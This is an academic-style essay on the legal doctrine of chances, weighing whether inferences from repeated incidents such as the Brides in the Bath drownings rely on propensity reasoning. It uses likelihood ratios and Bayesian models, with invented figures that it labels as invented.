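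Imwinkelried largely accepts the psychological complaint. He notes that evidence relevant for another reason is still relevant to character, and that a juror who gives it even slight thought will probably notice. But he argues that jurors don't have to reason from character. Rothstein (2015) denies this in *The Doctrine of Chances, Brides of the Bath and a Reply*. He was answering Sean Sullivan, who had offered a probabilistic model meant to show that lawyers can present such evidence without propensity reasoning. Rothstein thinks propensity reasoning is a necessary step in the inference that the judge instructs jurors to make, so he says his objection is more than a prediction that they will disobey their instructions.

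Either complaint can be true without the other. In Marshall's example, a defendant is accused of killing a man who was blackmailing him over an earlier murder. The prosecutor proves the earlier murder to show motive. The inference relies on people's general fear of exposure, not on the defendant's propensity. But the jurors now know he is a murderer, and some will hold it against him. In the opposite case, an insurer raises the premium of a man who has had three house fires. She may have no opinion of his morals and may never wonder whether he is an arsonist, but she still assumes that whatever caused the fires, in him or in his house, is likely to cause more.

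The distinction matters to a trial judge because the remedies differ. A judge who worries about the psychological slide can warn the jurors or exclude the evidence under Rule 403. Imwinkelried would also exclude the evidence in some cases where the accused denies committing the act and formally accepts that whoever did it acted deliberately. None of these measures answers the logical complaint. If Rothstein is right, a judge who tells jurors to consider how unlikely so many accidents are, but to disregard any tendency of the accused, asks them to accept a conclusion while ignoring one of the premises that support it.

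It also matters to researchers. Psychologists can study the slide by giving mock jurors different instructions and seeing whether their verdicts change. Such experiments could not show whether the inference is sound without a propensity, because that is a question of logic.

### Two replies

Imwinkelried replies to the logical complaint that when evidence makes chance less credible, it makes every other explanation more credible, including some that involve no propensity. The drowning of three wives makes it more likely that Smith was a habitual killer, but also that somebody else was killing them, or that he was carrying out a single scheme. A juror who concludes only that the deaths were not all bad luck has not yet chosen among these explanations, and so has assumed nothing about Smith's inclinations.

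That fairly describes a juror who stops at rejecting chance, but a prosecutor needs jurors to go further. An unknown killer, or some hidden defect in the houses or the women, is also an alternative to chance, and either would mean acquitting Smith. To convict, the jurors need an explanation that connects the deaths to one another through Smith, and the question is whether any such explanation avoids relying on a propensity.

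A scheme is the best candidate. But if the only evidence of a scheme is that the deaths resemble each other, jurors who infer one are doing much the same thing as inferring that Smith is a man who drowns his wives. Marshall insists that a party who alleges a plan must have some grounds beyond the acts themselves. She cites Imwinkelried's own treatise, which says that courts satisfied with similarity alone are "arguably permitting the proponent to introduce propensity evidence". He was discussing proof of a plan, not the doctrine of chances, but the warning also applies to his reply. The Crown had other grounds in Smith's case, including the wills and his refusal of lodgings without a bath, but a prosecutor whose only evidence is a string of infant deaths has none.

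The other reply accepts that the inference depends on a tendency to repeat but denies that such a tendency has to be a trait of character. The strongest example is the grudge B may bear against A on Wigmore's hunting trip. Marshall would put this under relationships and say that it involves no propensity. A grudge is a propensity in the plain sense of the word, but the difference matters little because she and Rothstein could agree about what the jurors are assuming.

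In *State v. Tena*, which Imwinkelried describes, Oregon's courts had to decide how broadly this idea applies. A man on trial for striking his girlfriend in 2011 said that he had tripped. Prosecutors proved that he had attacked his former wife in 1997 and another girlfriend in 2004. The intermediate appeal court treated the attacks as evidence of a hostile motive towards his domestic partners, like hostility towards a single enemy. The Oregon Supreme Court reversed, because it was not enough that the women belonged to the same class. The record suggested that he had attacked them for other reasons, including jealousy and disputes over child care. Marshall had rejected the same argument in discrimination cases. If hostility to a whole class of people counts as a relationship, a prosecutor could prove a defendant's relationship with the police by calling officers he had sworn at, and the ban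 would mean very little.

Smith's wives are closer to the women in *Tena* than to Wigmore's A. Money links their deaths, which is more than the prosecutors in *Tena* could show. Wanting money is not peculiar to bad people, but hardly any husband would drown his wife to inherit £2,500. The other deaths help the Crown because they suggest that Smith was one of the few who would, and that is hard to see as a morally neutral tendency. So the reply that a tendency is not yet a moral trait works well for the hunting trip but poorly for the doctrine's most famous case.

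Rothstein's claim is easier to defend the more broadly "propensity" is defined. If the word covers grudges and settled schemes as well as vices, it is very nearly true that a series can't incriminate someone without a propensity, but the ban on character evidence may not extend to everything in that broad a category. The ban certainly applies if the word covers only moral traits, but the claim is then false in the case of B and his gun.

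### Rothstein's concession and what survives it

In 2015 Rothstein conceded that the propensity on which the doctrine depends may not be the kind the ban targets, which changes the practical significance of his argument. He also accepts that the doctrine correctly describes when evidence of other incidents is relevant and how much it proves. He thinks judges who properly understand the rule and its exceptions will often admit such evidence when it is strong, and will exclude it only when it is extremely prejudicial or proves little. He expects the results to resemble those of a more exact probabilistic method, particularly if judges check separately for prejudice after finding the evidence relevant.

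This is much more optimistic than his view in 1995, when he thought that the rule left judges free to decide either way. The two positions are compatible if the contradiction came from reading the ban as covering every propensity and disappears on a narrower reading. But courts may not read the ban narrowly. Rule 404(b)(1) refers only to "character", but the Supreme Court wrote in *Old Chief v. United States* (1997) that propensity would be an "improper basis" for conviction, and the appeal court in *Becker* said that no link in the reasoning may be "the inference that the defendant has the propensity to commit the crime charged". That test makes it hard to defend the doctrine on the ground that it relies on a very specific tendency and not on general wickedness, because a tendency to commit the crime charged is itself very specific.

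The reasons for the ban give the concession partial support. Marshall quotes a 1991 article in which Susan Marlene Davies, contrary to Imwinkelried, takes the psychological research to support the idea that people act predictably according to their characters. Even on Imwinkelried's reading, a man's record of doing one particular thing in one particular situation may predict his behavior better than a general judgment of his character, so jurors are less likely to make too much of it. But they are no less likely to punish him for the other incidents. Jurors who believe that Smith drowned Burnham and Lofty will want to punish him for it, however narrowly anyone describes the tendency.

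After the concession, Rothstein and Imwinkelried still disagree about the logic, but in most courts their disagreement no longer determines whether the evidence is admitted. Oregon is an exception. Its Supreme Court defines character as a "disposition or propensity" and also accepts the doctrine of chances. Those positions are consistent only if Imwinkelried is right that the inference needs no propensity. If Rothstein is right, the court must narrow its definition or give up the doctrine.

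Scholars also disagree somewhat about what to call the evidence. Bavli, who shares Rothstein's doubts about the usual defence, thinks the evidence is "best understood" as character evidence, though he allows that it need not always be understood that way. He would create an open exception for it, while Rothstein thinks the existing rule does about as well as anyone can expect in a large court system whose lawyers, judges and jurors know little about probability. The rulings that Marshall collected are a reason to doubt Rothstein's view. They come from discrimination suits, where the doctrine of chances is seldom mentioned by name, but they suggest that judges who don't acknowledge relying on a propensity won't ask how strong it is.

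The most concrete difference is over proof that the other incidents were deliberate, which Imwinkelried would often keep from the jurors. If the inference depends on a guilty person's tendency to repeat, such proof makes it much stronger. If Smith had confessed to drowning Lofty, the confession would have been the most informative evidence about her death, and the judge would have had to decide whether the jurors could hear it without convicting him for that murder instead of the one charged.

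## The inference as a likelihood ratio, with a worked example

In *Probative Inference from Phenomenal Coincidence* (2015), Sean Sullivan tried to rebuild the doctrine of chances on sound probability theory. According to the abstract of Rothstein's 2015 reply, Sullivan proposed a way to calculate the odds and argued that lawyers can offer the evidence without propensity reasoning. The abstract does not give Sullivan's hypotheses or equations. Rothstein denies that anyone can do the calculation without assuming a propensity.

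One way to test that denial is to do the calculation and look for the propensity.

### Evidence and prior probability

Sullivan's *A Likelihood Story* (2019) sets out a general theory of proof that suggests a way to defend his claim about the doctrine. He argues that jurors should compare how well each side's story accounts for the evidence and ignore prior odds.

Sullivan illustrates the idea with two cups. One holds five white marbles and one red, and the other holds five red and one white. Someone secretly picks a cup, and a player draws a white marble from it. Most players conclude that it came from the mostly white cup. That cup yields a white marble 5/6 of the time and the other cup 1/6 of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 5. The players don't ask how likely the person was to pick that cup, and Sullivan thinks the question makes little sense because the person chose deliberately.

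Sullivan thinks the same about crimes. If jurors must begin with a prior probability that the defendant did it, some will base it on prejudice. His example is a juror in *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), who told the others that the defendant was guilty of sexual harassment because he was Mexican. On his theory, a civil plaintiff needs a likelihood ratio above 1, and a prosecutor needs one of at least 10.

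A standard puzzle shows what Sullivan would exclude. A thousand people are watching a rodeo, and the receipts show that only 499 of them paid. Nobody thinks a court should order a spectator picked at random to pay for a ticket, even though the 50.1% chance that he sneaked in seems enough to make him liable. Sullivan argues that the receipts would look the same whether or not this particular spectator had paid, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the 50.1% is only a prior probability. On his reading, a person's character is also a prior probability, and Rule 404 bars jurors from using it to decide what the person did on one occasion.

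This gives the doctrine of chances a promising defence. If the ban covers only prior probabilities, lawyers may use evidence that works through the likelihood ratio, as the coincidence argument seems to do when it asks jurors which story better explains three drownings. But the other drownings still have to pass the test that the rodeo receipts failed, and on Rothstein's argument they pass only if a man who had murdered Mundy was more likely than other husbands to murder the next two. Applying Sullivan's test to the drownings therefore requires first deciding whether murderers are likely to kill again.

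Sullivan accepts a related problem, that his theory doesn't settle which question jurors should ask. He imagines a driver who blames a crash on her brakes, and a plaintiff who replies with figures showing how rarely brakes fail. If the jurors are deciding whether the brakes failed, the figures are a prior probability. If they are deciding whether she drove carelessly, the figures help them judge how likely a crash would have been had she driven well, and so affect the likelihood ratio. The doctrine of chances has the same problem when the figures show how rarely people drown in the bath by accident.

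### What the jurors are asked to compare

Suppose the jurors ask whether Smith murdered Mundy or she drowned by accident. The new evidence, that Burnham and Lofty drowned too, then enters through the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that both would drown if he had murdered Mundy, divided by the chance that both would drown if she had died by accident. If the murder of one wife has no bearing on what happens to the next, the two chances are equal, the ratio is 1 and the evidence is irrelevant.

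Suppose they ask instead whether he murdered all three women or all three drowned by accident. Three women are dead in their baths under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio of the deaths is 1, regardless of any assumption about murderers. The comparison then depends entirely on the prior odds, meaning how often a man murders three wives compared with how often a man loses three by accident. The chance of three murders is the chance of one, times the chance of a second given the first, times the chance of a third given the first two. Cubing the chance of one murder assumes that a man who has murdered one wife is no more likely than any other man to murder the next.

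Jurors could also ask whether Smith is the sort of husband who drowns his wives. The likelihood ratio is then enormous, because three drownings are far more probable with such a husband than with an ordinary one. This version comes closest to the way lawyers talk about coincidence, but it makes the tendency part of the hypothesis, and Rule 404(b)(1) bars jurors from using that tendency as an intermediate step. Rewording the question moves the assumption about repetition without removing it.

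The philosopher Neven Sesardic (2007), in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?*, separated these pieces in his discussion of Sally Clark, an English solicitor. Her son Christopher died in November 1996 at eleven weeks old, and her son Harry died about a year later at eight weeks. In 1999 a court sentenced her to life imprisonment for murdering both. She won her second appeal in 2003, mainly because microbiological findings that nobody had disclosed at the trial had come to light. Sesardic takes no position on her guilt. He compares the hypothesis that both boys died of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the name doctors give to an infant death that they cannot explain after a full investigation, with the hypothesis that she murdered both. The odds between them are the product of three ratios:

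odds of double SIDS against double murder = (one SIDS death ÷ one murder) × (a second SIDS death given a first ÷ a second murder given a first) × (the other evidence if double SIDS ÷ the other evidence if double murder)

All assumptions about repetition enter through the middle ratio. In figures that Sesardic discusses, the statistician Philip Dawid put the chance of a SIDS death in a family like Clark's at 1 in 8,543 and the chance of an infant's murder at about 1 in 92,000, which makes a single death about eleven times more likely to be SIDS than murder. If neither were any more likely the second time, two deaths would be about 120 times more likely to be double SIDS than double murder, so the second death would make murder less likely relative to SIDS. A second death can favor murder only if a mother who has killed one child is more likely to kill another than a family with one SIDS death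 is to have a second.

Sesardic thinks the statisticians who commented on the case got all three ratios wrong. His objection to their ratio for a single death shows how hard it is to estimate how often innocent events happen. Dawid's murder figure rested on seven recorded homicides in 1997 and left out seventeen suspicious deaths that coroners mostly reclassify as homicides later, while the police recorded about thirty homicides a year. Some SIDS deaths are also undetected murders, perhaps 10% to 20% by several estimates. Because SIDS deaths far outnumber recorded murders, reclassifying even a tenth of them as murders more than doubles the murder rate. On Sesardic's figures for the general population, the ratio of SIDS to murder falls from about 17 to about 6. Imwinkelried noticed the same flaw in public health data and thought it usually favoured the defence, as it did here by a factor of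 about three.

Mortera and Dawid (2008) explain in *Probability and evidence* that courts often tell forensic experts to state only a likelihood ratio, so that jurors can combine it with their own prior odds, which may reasonably differ. This works when the expert can calculate the ratio without judging the defendant's habits. For a series of drownings, no expert could calculate a ratio that bears on Mundy's death without a figure for how often murderers kill again.

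### When every husband carries the same risk

With invented figures, we can vary the assumption about repetition while keeping everything else fixed. Suppose a wife drowns in her bath by accident in 1 marriage in 10,000, and a husband drowns his wife in the bath in 1 marriage in 100,000. Suppose also that nobody else drowns wives and that the other evidence about each death is neutral. A million marriages would then produce about 100 accidental drownings and 10 murders. If all we know about a woman is that she drowned in her bath, the chance that her husband murdered her is 10 in 110, or 9.1%.

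Now suppose that a man has lost three wives this way, that every husband has the same small chance of murdering a wife, and that a man who has done it once is no more likely to do it again. The chance that all three women drowned by accident is 10/11 × 10/11 × 10/11, or 75.1%. The chance that he murdered at least one is therefore 24.9%, but the chance that he murdered Mundy is still 9.1%.

Imwinkelried's conclusion that "one or some" of the incidents were not accidents becomes more probable here without assuming a propensity. The calculation also supports Wigmore's general claim, which Imwinkelried quotes, that each repetition makes innocent mishap a worse explanation of the whole series. But Wigmore went on to conclude that B had fired deliberately at A on the third occasion, and this version of the example doesn't support that kind of conclusion about any one death.

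Even the rise to 24.9% is less impressive than it looks, because it comes only from asking about more deaths. In Sullivan's example of the same effect, someone who knows nothing about a defendant charged with two unrelated murders might put the chance of guilt on each at 50%. That person must then believe there is a 75% chance that the defendant committed at least one of them, despite having heard no evidence. Sullivan uses the example to criticise representing ignorance as a 50% probability, but it also shows that the probability of guilt on "at least one" charge can rise simply because there are more charges.

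An ordinary husband who marries three times has a 1 in a trillion chance of losing all three wives by accident and a 1 in 1,000 trillion chance of murdering all three. Three accidents are therefore a thousand times more likely than three murders, though a prosecutor would be tempted to tell the jurors the first figure. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022), on the investigation of suspected medical misconduct, makes the general point that only the ratio of the two probabilities matters.

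Courts have sometimes required a connection between the incidents. Bavli finds this requirement in class actions, where lawyers want to prove thousands of claims from a sample. In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes*, the Supreme Court refused to let about one and a half million employees rely on testimony about how other employees' managers had treated them. The employees worked for the same company but under different store managers. The three drownings in this version are connected just as loosely, because having the same husband does not change the women's risk of murder.

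### When a few husbands are dangerous

Suppose the risk of murder is distributed differently, so that 1 husband in 10,000 has a 10% chance of drowning each wife he marries and the others would never do it. The average is still 1 murder in 100,000 marriages, so after one drowning the chance of murder is still 9.1%.

After three drownings, by contrast, the husband is almost certainly dangerous. Among a trillion husbands who each marry three times, about one ordinary husband will lose all three wives by accident, while about 100,300 of the 100 million dangerous husbands will lose all three. The chance that he murdered Mundy is about 99.9%. Most of the remaining 0.1% is the chance that he is dangerous but she drowned by accident.

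The likelihood ratio for the charged death gives the same result. If he murdered Mundy, he is certainly one of the dangerous husbands, and the chance that both later wives will drown is about 1 in 100. If she drowned by accident, he is probably an ordinary husband, and the chance is about 1 in a million. The ratio is about 9,900, which raises the odds of murder from 1:10 to about 990:1. A single later drowning would have raised the probability of murder from 9.1% to 98.9%.

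In Sesardic's terms, only the chance of a second murder given a first has changed much. It was 1 in 100,000 when every husband carried the same risk, and it is now 1 in 10. The chance of three accidents in a row and the suspicion raised by a single death are almost unchanged.

The risk can also lie anywhere between these extremes. In the following table, the average murder rate stays at 1 in 100,000 marriages while the risk is concentrated in a smaller and smaller group of husbands.

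| Husbands who carry the risk | Their risk of murder in each marriage | Chance that he murdered at least one of the three wives | Chance that he murdered Mundy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 100,000 | 24.9% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 93.0% | 84.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 99.999% | 99.9% |

The improbability of three accidental drownings is 1 in a trillion in every row. If the inference rested on that improbability, as Imwinkelried argues, the rows would give much the same answer. Instead, the answers range from 9.1% to 99.9% for the charged death, and from 24.9% to near certainty for his more cautious conclusion that at least one death was not an accident. So even the cautious conclusion is strong enough to interest a court only if there is a link between the deaths. This is good evidence for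 Rothstein's claim that the disparity depends on guilty people repeating their crimes.

Imwinkelried could correctly answer that the calculation begins without any view of Smith. The 1 in 10,000 applies to every husband in the country. This is roughly what Mortera and Dawid suggest as a way of formalising the presumption of innocence, which is to set the prior odds as if no evidence distinguished the suspect from any other potential suspect. A juror who reasons this way need not dislike Smith or have heard about his swindles. But the juror does have to believe that some husbands are dangerous and stay dangerous from one marriage to the next, and the drownings lead to the verdict on Mundy by showing that Smith is very probably one of those husbands.

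A more technical answer is to treat the 1 in 10 chance of a second murder given a first as a bare correlation between deaths, without saying what kind of man Smith is. But nobody would believe the figure unless they thought there was something lasting about him. Bavli considers a similar answer in discussing *Hilao v. Estate of Marcos*, a class action over torture and killings under the former president of the Philippines. The court allowed jurors to work out damages for 9,541 claims partly from a random sample of 137. Bavli concedes that in theory the jurors could have relied on a purely statistical connection between the claims. But he points out that courts wouldn't accept this, because it would let them combine claims that had nothing to do with each other. They want to know what connects the claims, and he thinks that in *Hilao* it was Marcos's propensity to act in a certain way.

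The example is also a problem for a theory that leaves out prior odds. If the jurors ask whether a husband is dangerous, a single drowning gives a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, because a dangerous husband loses a wife in about 10% of his marriages and an ordinary one in 0.01%. That ratio is a hundred times the minimum Sullivan would require in a criminal case, yet the chance that the husband is dangerous is only 9.1%. Sullivan could reply that jurors shouldn't ask that question, because the charge concerns an act and not a type of man. If they ask about the act, one drowning sensibly gives a ratio of 1. Three drownings then give the ratio of 9,900, which depends on the figure for repetition. His theory would let the jurors use that ratio, as long as the propensity was included in the likelihood ratio and not presented as a prior probability.

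### When something innocent also repeats

So far, bad luck has been the only innocent explanation for a drowning. Suppose that 1 household in 10,000 also has a hidden hazard, such as a faulty water heater that the husband takes from house to house, and that the hazard causes the wife to drown by accident in 10% of those marriages. The chance that a single drowning was murder then falls slightly, to 8.3%, because there are more accidents.

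Among a trillion husbands who each marry three times, about 100,300 dangerous husbands will still lose all three wives, but so will about 100,300 husbands with a hidden hazard. The chance that Smith murdered Mundy therefore falls from 99.9% to about 50%.

If he had lost a fourth wife, or a tenth, the chance of murder would still be about 50%, because a dangerous husband and a hazardous heater produce drownings at the same rate. With the same evidence, the answer would change a lot if hazardous heaters were more or less common. If only 1 household in a million had one, the chance of murder would be about 99%, and if 1 in 1,000 had one, it would be about 9%.

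This supports Imwinkelried's reply that disproving chance also makes explanations without a propensity more credible. The deaths raise the probability of the hazard from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2. A juror who concludes only that something other than bad luck was at work is relying on dependence between the incidents, which doesn't always come from a propensity. To convict, though, that juror needs to compare how common dangerous husbands are with how common hazards are, and so must consider how many men have a tendency to murder their wives.

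The hazard also shows that Rothstein's argument concerns both the tendency of guilty people to repeat their crimes and the tendency of innocent accidents to recur. If we keep the hazardous households but return to a country where every husband carries the same small risk of murder, three drownings reduce the chance that Smith murdered Mundy from about 8% to about 0.01%, because they make a heater a much more likely cause. The defence would then want the jurors to hear about the other wives. An inherited illness could have had the same effect in the cases of Woods and Clark, who were both accused over infant deaths. This is one reason why a series of infant deaths is harder to interpret than a series of drowned brides.

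A husband who has found a wife drowned may also take more care, which makes a second accident less likely. Suppose that he halves the risk of an accident in his next marriage, that a murderer does not, and that a murderer is no more likely than other husbands to kill his next wife. The next wife's chance of drowning is then 11 in 100,000 if the first death was murder and 6 in 100,000 if it was an accident. Her death gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 in favour of murder and raises the chance that he killed the first wife from 9.1% to about 15%. If a few husbands are dangerous, one later death gives a ratio of about 900.

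If the hidden-hazard version leaves the chance of murder at 50%, the prosecutor needs evidence that a murderer would be more likely to leave behind than a faulty heater. There was plenty in Smith's case. The women died in lodgings in Herne Bay, Blackpool and Highgate, so a hazard in one building could not explain all three deaths. Smith also turned down lodgings because they had no bath, and a man who didn't know that his wives were in danger had no reason to insist on one. If that refusal were ten times as likely from a murderer as from an unlucky husband, it would raise the chance of murder from 50% to about 91%. The wills and the insurance would raise it further. A prosecutor with only a list of deaths has no such evidence, and has to hope that the jurors think dangerous people are much more common than hidden hazards.

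## A Bayesian model in which each person has their own rate

The bathtub example divided husbands into ordinary and dangerous ones, but real people differ by degrees. A more general model gives each person their own rate, the chance that they will do a certain thing when they have the occasion. Nobody knows the rate, but other incidents are evidence about it, and the rate is evidence about the charged act. Bavli (2022), in *An Aggregation Theory of Character Evidence*, proposed a model of this kind to explain why American courts so often depart from the ban on character evidence. He relied on it again when he argued for an open exception to the ban.

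His term "aggregation evidence" covers any proof in which jurors draw conclusions about one event from other events of the same general kind. Examples include a robbery defendant's earlier robberies, the sums paid to other injured people (used to set damages for pain), and the prices of comparable properties (used to set compensation when the government takes property). Courts treat these kinds of proof very differently, but the statistical problem is the same.

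### Spread and bias

Bavli begins with what makes a judgment accurate. He defines the correct judgment as the one a court would reach with perfect information. If a court could try the same case many times, with different jurors and lawyers, the outcomes would vary. Their spread is the variance, and the gap between their average and the correct judgment is the bias. The two combine in a standard formula:

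mean squared error = variance + bias²

In one of his examples, the correct award of damages is $100,000. One kind of trial, repeated four times, produces awards of $0, $50,000, $150,000 and $200,000. Another produces $90,000, $93,000, $97,000 and $100,000. The first kind is unbiased because its awards average $100,000, while awards in the second average $5,000 too low. But the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is about $79,000 in the first kind and about $6,300 in the second. A court can therefore make judgments more accurate by admitting evidence that biases jurors a little, if it also makes their verdicts much less erratic.

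Bavli then separates two sources of spread. In *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo*, workers at a meat-processing plant sued for pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Nobody had precise records, so an expert timed a sample of workers and calculated an average, which was 18 minutes a day in some departments. The workers' true times differed from one another, and Bavli calls this event variability. A jury's estimate of one worker's time could also miss that worker's true time, and he calls this judgment variability. In symbols, worker *i*'s true time αᵢ comes from a distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and the jury's finding α̂ᵢ comes from a distribution centred on the true time, with variance σ²:

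αᵢ ~ (μ, τ²)

α̂ᵢ ~ (αᵢ, σ²)

The sample average helps a jury most when τ² is small and σ² is large, that is, when the workers are much alike and there is little direct evidence about any one of them. If some workers took five minutes and others forty, an average of 18 would be little help in estimating a particular worker's time.

### How a record changes the estimate

For a crime or an act of discrimination, αᵢ has only two values, 1 if the person did it on that occasion and 0 if not. The mean μ then becomes a probability, *p*, which is the person's rate. In Bavli's account, ordinary character evidence works by changing the jurors' estimate of *p*. He describes the change in words, but a standard formula from Bayesian statistics makes it exact when people's rates follow a common type of distribution called a beta distribution:

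estimated rate = (M × m + k) ÷ (M + n)

Here *m* is the average rate among people in general, *n* is the number of earlier occasions on which we know what this person did, and *k* is the number of those occasions on which they did the thing in question. *M* is the number of occasions we would have to observe before the person's own record counted as much as the general average. It is larger the more alike people are.

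Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of all dismissals are discriminatory, and that a plaintiff proves discrimination in three of a manager's four earlier dismissals. If managers differ greatly, so that *M* is 2, the estimated chance that his next dismissal will be discriminatory is 52%. If *M* is 20, it is 17%. If managers are nearly identical and *M* is 1,000, it is 5.3%, so the record has barely changed the estimate. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because the estimate moves from the manager's own rate of 75% towards the general average. If everybody had exactly the same rate, no record could change the estimate, which is Rothstein's argument in algebraic form.

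The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on how much people differ, and Bavli's treatment of those differences is the weakest part of his account. His two levels of variability cover one person's acts and the jurors' findings about them, but not how rates differ between people. He has jurors begin with a "noninformative" prior, which contains no particular information about the defendant. Statisticians often use that term for a prior that treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which in the formula means setting *m* to 50% and *M* to 2. Jurors who used that prior for George Joseph Smith would start by assuming he had an even chance of murdering each woman he married. Bavli can hardly intend that. A sensible juror would start from what husbands are generally like, but that prior would be informative, and the juror would need a source for the information.

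The model offers an explanation of why the law excludes most evidence of this kind. Proof of earlier robberies pulls jurors' judgment towards the defendant's average, which misleads them if he acted differently this time. Bavli calls this a "policy-disfavored bias" and compares it to bias based on race or gender, which courts would resist even if it made verdicts more accurate on average. The law is meant to allow for the possibility that a person has improved. In Bavli's terms, Rule 404 gives extra weight to bias from judging character, and it excludes the evidence without a case-by-case weighing. The drawback is that judges must also exclude evidence that would reduce the spread of verdicts enough to outweigh the bias.

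### A hypothesis test before the update

Bavli thinks evidence offered under the doctrine of chances, which he calls objective-chance evidence, is worth that bias. He distinguishes it from ordinary character evidence by the order of the reasoning:

1. The jurors suppose that every incident was an accident.
2. They consider how improbable such a series of accidents would be.
3. If it is improbable enough, they reject the supposition and conclude that at least one incident was deliberate.
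4. Only then do they revise their estimate of the defendant's rate, and with it the probability that he committed the charged act.

With ordinary character evidence, each earlier robbery counts separately. In this sequence, one other drowning is relevant only in combination with the rest, and only if the combination is improbable enough for the jurors to reject accident.

The first three steps are a hypothesis test, the kind scientists use to decide whether an experimental result could easily be due to chance. The test fits badly in Bavli's Bayesian account, because someone who reasons with Bayes' theorem doesn't need a threshold. Each incident multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, however small the change. A threshold would give no weight to a series that fell just short and full weight to one that just passed.

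The test also considers only one hypothesis, accident. In the bathtub example, three accidents were just as improbable when the danger was concentrated in fewer husbands. A juror applying the test would therefore reject accident even where every husband carried the same risk. That would be a mistake, because in that case three accidents were more likely than three murders.

Bavli's notation makes the mistake easier to overlook. He uses μ for the probability that the person did the act, then for the probability that he did not, and then for the very low probability that somebody drowns by accident in a bath. The last two are easy to confuse. Multiplying together each wife's chance of drowning by accident gives the 1 in a trillion of the bathtub example. To find the probability that all three drownings were accidents, if nothing connects them, a juror has to multiply together the chances that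 each drowning, given that it happened, was an accident. This gave 75%.

Researchers who link crimes for the police use a Bayesian test that avoids this trouble. *A Statistical Approach to Crime Linkage* (2014) compares the hypothesis that one offender committed two crimes with the hypothesis that different offenders did. Each hypothesis has a prior probability, and the crimes' similarities and differences update these probabilities through a likelihood ratio, which the paper calls a Bayes factor. The test explicitly assumes that offenders behave consistently, so the factor is large when the crimes share distinctive features. An analyst who doubts that assumption can see where it enters the calculation and change it.

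A threshold makes more sense as a rule for judges, who face a yes-or-no decision about whether the jurors will hear about the other drownings. Bavli argues that the test guarantees precise evidence, because jurors can reject chance only if the incidents are numerous, similar to one another and to the charged one, and certain to have happened. His example is a defendant whose previous homes have burned down. Such fires are separate, rare and easy to verify.

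But the causes of the fires are uncertain. To estimate how often this owner burns down his property, the jurors need to know how many of the fires he started, and the evidence about the earlier fires may be no better than the evidence about the last one. Bavli notes that overwhelming proof that Smith had murdered his two later wives would make their deaths even stronger evidence against him. The formula for a person's rate gives the same result, because a proven murder adds 1 to *k*, while a drowning of unknown cause in effect adds only a fraction.

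### What remains when chance is rejected

Bavli defines an event as happening "by chance" if its cause lay outside the defendant's intent or control. This is narrower than ordinary usage, in which saying that something didn't happen by chance leaves many possibilities open. If Mundy had killed herself, for example, Bavli would count her death as chance as far as Smith was concerned. Jurors who reject chance in this sense have therefore found the defendant responsible.

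The hypothesis is now much harder to reject, because it includes the travelling water heater and even a stranger who follows a man around and kills his wives. Statistics on how often people drown by accident can justify rejecting three unconnected accidents, but not these other explanations.

Courts have faced this problem in accusations against nurses. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) analyses one such accusation with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain facts affect which others, with a table of probabilities for each fact. In this network, a cluster of deaths could be caused by the nurse being a serial killer or by some unknown change at the hospital. If investigators find a cluster but no strong evidence that the nurse harmed any particular patient, the probability of an unknown change is about 90%, and that of a serial killer is close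 to zero. If they also have the strongest possible evidence about one patient, the probability of a serial killer rises to just under 90%, which still leaves considerable doubt.

These percentages come from subjective inputs and would change in another hospital, and the paper says that murder by nurses is arguably only half as common as the network assumes. But they show how a cluster can be strong evidence against coincidence and hardly any evidence against a nurse. The paper also explains why the evidence about a single patient may be less independent of the cluster than it looks. In the prosecution of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse who was convicted of murdering patients and later cleared, a medical expert called some incidents suspicious because she had been present at so many. Adding that opinion to the evidence from the cluster counts the cluster twice.

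### Why Bavli classes it as character evidence

Bavli considers two ways for jurors to get from "at least one of these drownings was not an accident" to a conclusion about Mundy's death. They can conclude that Smith had a propensity to murder his wives and acted on it. Or they can reason that her death was one of the three, and therefore has a one-third share in the increased probability that somebody was murdered. He thinks jurors may do some of each, but that the propensity reasoning accounts for nearly all of the evidence's probative force. He therefore classes it as character evidence, even though he says propensity isn't strictly necessary for it to be relevant.

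Bavli concedes too much to the second line of reasoning. As the bathtub example showed, two more drownings don't change the probability that Mundy was murdered if nothing connects the deaths. So jurors need a connection between the incidents for the evidence to be relevant, and Bavli could have argued that part of his case more strongly.

Whether the connection has to be the defendant's character is a separate question. When Bavli discusses class actions, he asks what connects the claims and accepts that in many of them it is not anyone's propensity. In *Tyson Foods*, for instance, the connection was that the workers had to put on similar gear. He finds character evidence only where one person's tendency connects the claims, as he thinks it did in those against Marcos. He hardly asks what connects the drownings, because he assumes from the start that the alternative to chance is the defendant's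 propensity.

His claim that the evidence is unusually accurate is partly convincing. Lawyers mostly offer it where other proof is scarce, such as proof of what an employer was thinking or whether a crime took place. On his model, that is where information about other events is most useful. He adds that jurors are unlikely to fall back on prejudice about a defendant's race or accent, because the series lets them judge between chance and design so precisely that their preconceptions have little influence. This may be true of their preconceptions about the defendant, but they still need beliefs about other things, such as how common hazardous water heaters are.

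### What a shared rate may stand for

A person may have a high rate *p* for reasons that have nothing to do with character. Bavli imagines an owner on trial for arson whose five previous houses also burned down, each soon after he had insured it. Several explanations would connect the six fires. He may be the sort of man who will burn a house for money. He may have been in debt throughout those years and done something he would never have considered if solvent. He may have carried out a single plan, made before the first fire, to buy and burn six houses. Or he may buy cheap houses with bad wiring and insure each promptly, as a careful owner would.

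Suppose that each of the four explanations gives every house a 30% chance of burning. The probability of six fires is then 0.3⁶, or about 1 in 1,400, under each explanation, so the likelihood ratio between any two is 1. If unconnected fires happen to 1 house in 100, the six fires multiply the odds of each explanation against coincidence by more than 700 million, but they don't change the odds between the explanations. A juror who thought debt twice as likely as dishonesty before hearing about the fires should still think so afterwards.

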